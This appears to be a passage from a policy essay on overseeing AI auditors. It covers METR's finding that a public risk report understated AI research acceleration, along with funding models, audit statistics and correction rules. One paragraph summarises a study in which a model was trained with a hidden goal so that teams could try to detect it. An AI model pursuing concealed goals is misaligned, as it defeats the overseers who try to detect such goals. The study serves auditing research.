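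METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

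An auditor who checked only whether the public sentence was literally true might have passed it, since 1.97 is less than 2. METR concluded that the report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use that July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

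This is good evidence that outside scrutiny of AI developers is not merely for show. METR read something the public could not, found that the public version gave a misleading impression, and published that conclusion while its staff were working with the company's permission. METR had already published a critical finding in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to publish a revised version.

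The evidence that scrutiny changed Anthropic's conduct is weaker. Five days after METR's November reports, the company announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it attributed the decision to its expectations of future models. METR may have influenced the timing or the wording, or the company may have been about to make the announcement anyway. Revising a document also doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Anthropic volunteered for this scrutiny, so its case is little evidence of how scrutiny would affect a developer that would rather not have evaluators.

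Readers also have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. An outside scientist therefore can't check whether METR should have said 1.5 or 2.5.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, had warned about this problem in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise to verify, so outside investigators should mainly produce and publish new evidence. Other scientists can tell which investigators are competent and which are too friendly to the company only if the investigators explain their evidence and methods instead of publishing just a judgment.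 Where evidence has to stay secret for good reasons, the alternative is an inspector who can read the unredacted files, as the PCAOB does for financial audits. Redaction is therefore one of the best arguments for an inspector of AI auditors.

### Other ways to pay and oversee AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", which would provide such an inspector. They would also add standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. The KPMG leak shows why cooling-off periods matter, but in a field this small they would make inspectors harder to recruit. The people best qualified to inspect an AI audit mostly work for the developers or the evaluators, and fewer of them will take a job as an inspector if they have to wait a year between jobs.

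A payment pool modelled on Gujarat would address the auditor's incentives directly. Developers would pay a compulsory fee, and someone independent would choose each developer's auditor. There is precedent for such fees, since Congress already funds the PCAOB through compulsory fees on public companies and brokers. The pool would also be affordable. Even at $5 million an audit, auditing six developers every year would cost $30 million, far less than the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest with Accenture.

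Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from, and few organisations can examine a frontier model. A new auditor may also spend weeks learning how a developer's systems work, which the previous auditor already knew. Assigning each auditor for three years would make changes of auditor less frequent while still preventing a developer from dismissing a critic. An auditor paid a fixed fee may do as little as possible, which is why the back-checks in Gujarat were important and why a pool of auditors would probably need an inspector too.

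Insurers could also hire the auditors. After Enron, the accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed that companies buy insurance against errors in their accounts and that the insurer choose and pay the auditor. The insurer would want a strict audit because it would have to cover the losses. This might work for moderate AI harms, such as a data leak, but it works less well for catastrophes. No insurer could pay for the worst of them, and because an insurer can lose only its own capital, it has little reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times that much or a thousand times.

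Government officials could do the audits themselves. They would not depend on fees, and a law could give them the access and permanence that METR lacks. Bank supervision is a precedent, but supervisors with legal powers did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed and that supervisors had not pushed hard enough to get problems fixed. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of public bodies missing problems in AI. For years the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition software without measuring differences between demographic groups, until outside researchers showed how large those differences could be.

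Raji and colleagues also found that audit systems in other fields vary widely, from private testing of children's toys to public inspection of nursing homes. They consider independent selection and payment of auditors important, along with access, clear standards and published results, but they doubt that audits alone will hold companies to account. The Gujarat experiment changed several of these features at once, so it supports combining them more than it supports any one of them.

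A mixed system may be the most realistic for AI. Private and nonprofit auditors would do most of the work, a compulsory pool would pay them, and a small public body would assign them and read their files. The strongest objection is that politicians could weaken that body as they have tried to weaken the PCAOB. Another is that the body would have very few audits to learn from.

### Thirty audits in five years

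Suppose an overseer wants to know how often AI auditors give a clean report to a developer with a serious hidden problem. After five years of annual audits at six developers, it has 30 reports, none of which has turned out to be wrong.

Annual audits of six AI developers would produce only 30 audits in five years, so even if none had a known failure, the overseer could not rule out that nearly one audit in ten fails. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If the audits are independent, that rate is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, or about 9.5%. With 3,000 audits and no known failures, the upper limit would be about 0.1%. American auditors issue roughly that many opinions on internal control in a single year, while six AI developers would need 500 years to reach that number.

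The 9.5% limit is too low, because the calculation treats the audits as independent. If the same auditor uses the same flawed method at one developer every year, its five audits will probably succeed or fail together. If they always do, the overseer has only six independent results, and the upper limit rises to 39%. The calculation also assumes that every failure is discovered. If only one in five is, 30 audits with no known failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 50%.

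An overseer that waits for disasters will therefore learn far too slowly. PCAOB inspectors instead look for missing evidence in the audit files, which is much more common than a company collapsing. If AI audits were deficient as often as the financial audits inspected in 2024, the chance that all six files in the first year were sound would be 0.61^6, or about 5%. An inspector who could recognise a deficiency would almost certainly find one that year. But recognising one would require some agreement on how much evidence is enough, so the inspector would need the same standards that the auditors lack.

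An overseer could also get more cases by planting faults. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, failed. An overseer could run dozens of such exercises a year and learn which auditors and which kinds of access work best. The results would not give the failure rate of real audits, because the teams would know there was something to find and a natural fault may be harder to spot than a planted one, but the overseer would still learn more from them than from 30 clean reports.

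### Restatements and AI incident reports

Rice and Weber could test control opinions only because hundreds of companies had restated their accounts. In a restatement, a company withdraws its figures for a particular year and replaces them with new ones under the same accounting rules. Anyone can then look up who audited that year and what opinion the auditor gave.

AI incident reports are the nearest equivalent, but they are much harder to connect to an audit. If an auditor had given OpenAI a clean report before the Hugging Face break-in, someone would have to find out whether the test environment was within the audit's scope, whether it was already defective during the audit, and whether a competent auditor would have noticed.

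Conversely, a serious error may never produce an incident. Anthropic's August statement about its research speed harmed nobody directly, and the public learned that it was an understatement only because METR read the private version. The company's later announcement about its threshold did not correct the August statement. In finance, a company that found its published profit materially wrong would have to tell investors not to rely on the old figure.

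Legislators could create something similar for AI. If a developer learned that a safety report had been materially wrong when published, it would have to publish a correction identifying the passage. Each incident report could also name the latest audit that covered the failed safeguard. Corrections would be rare. About 2.7% of the mid-sized companies in the SEC's figures made a material restatement each year, and at that rate six AI developers would together publish one correction about every six years. But an inspector could tell from a single correction which audit files to open, which would often not be possible from an ordinary incident report.
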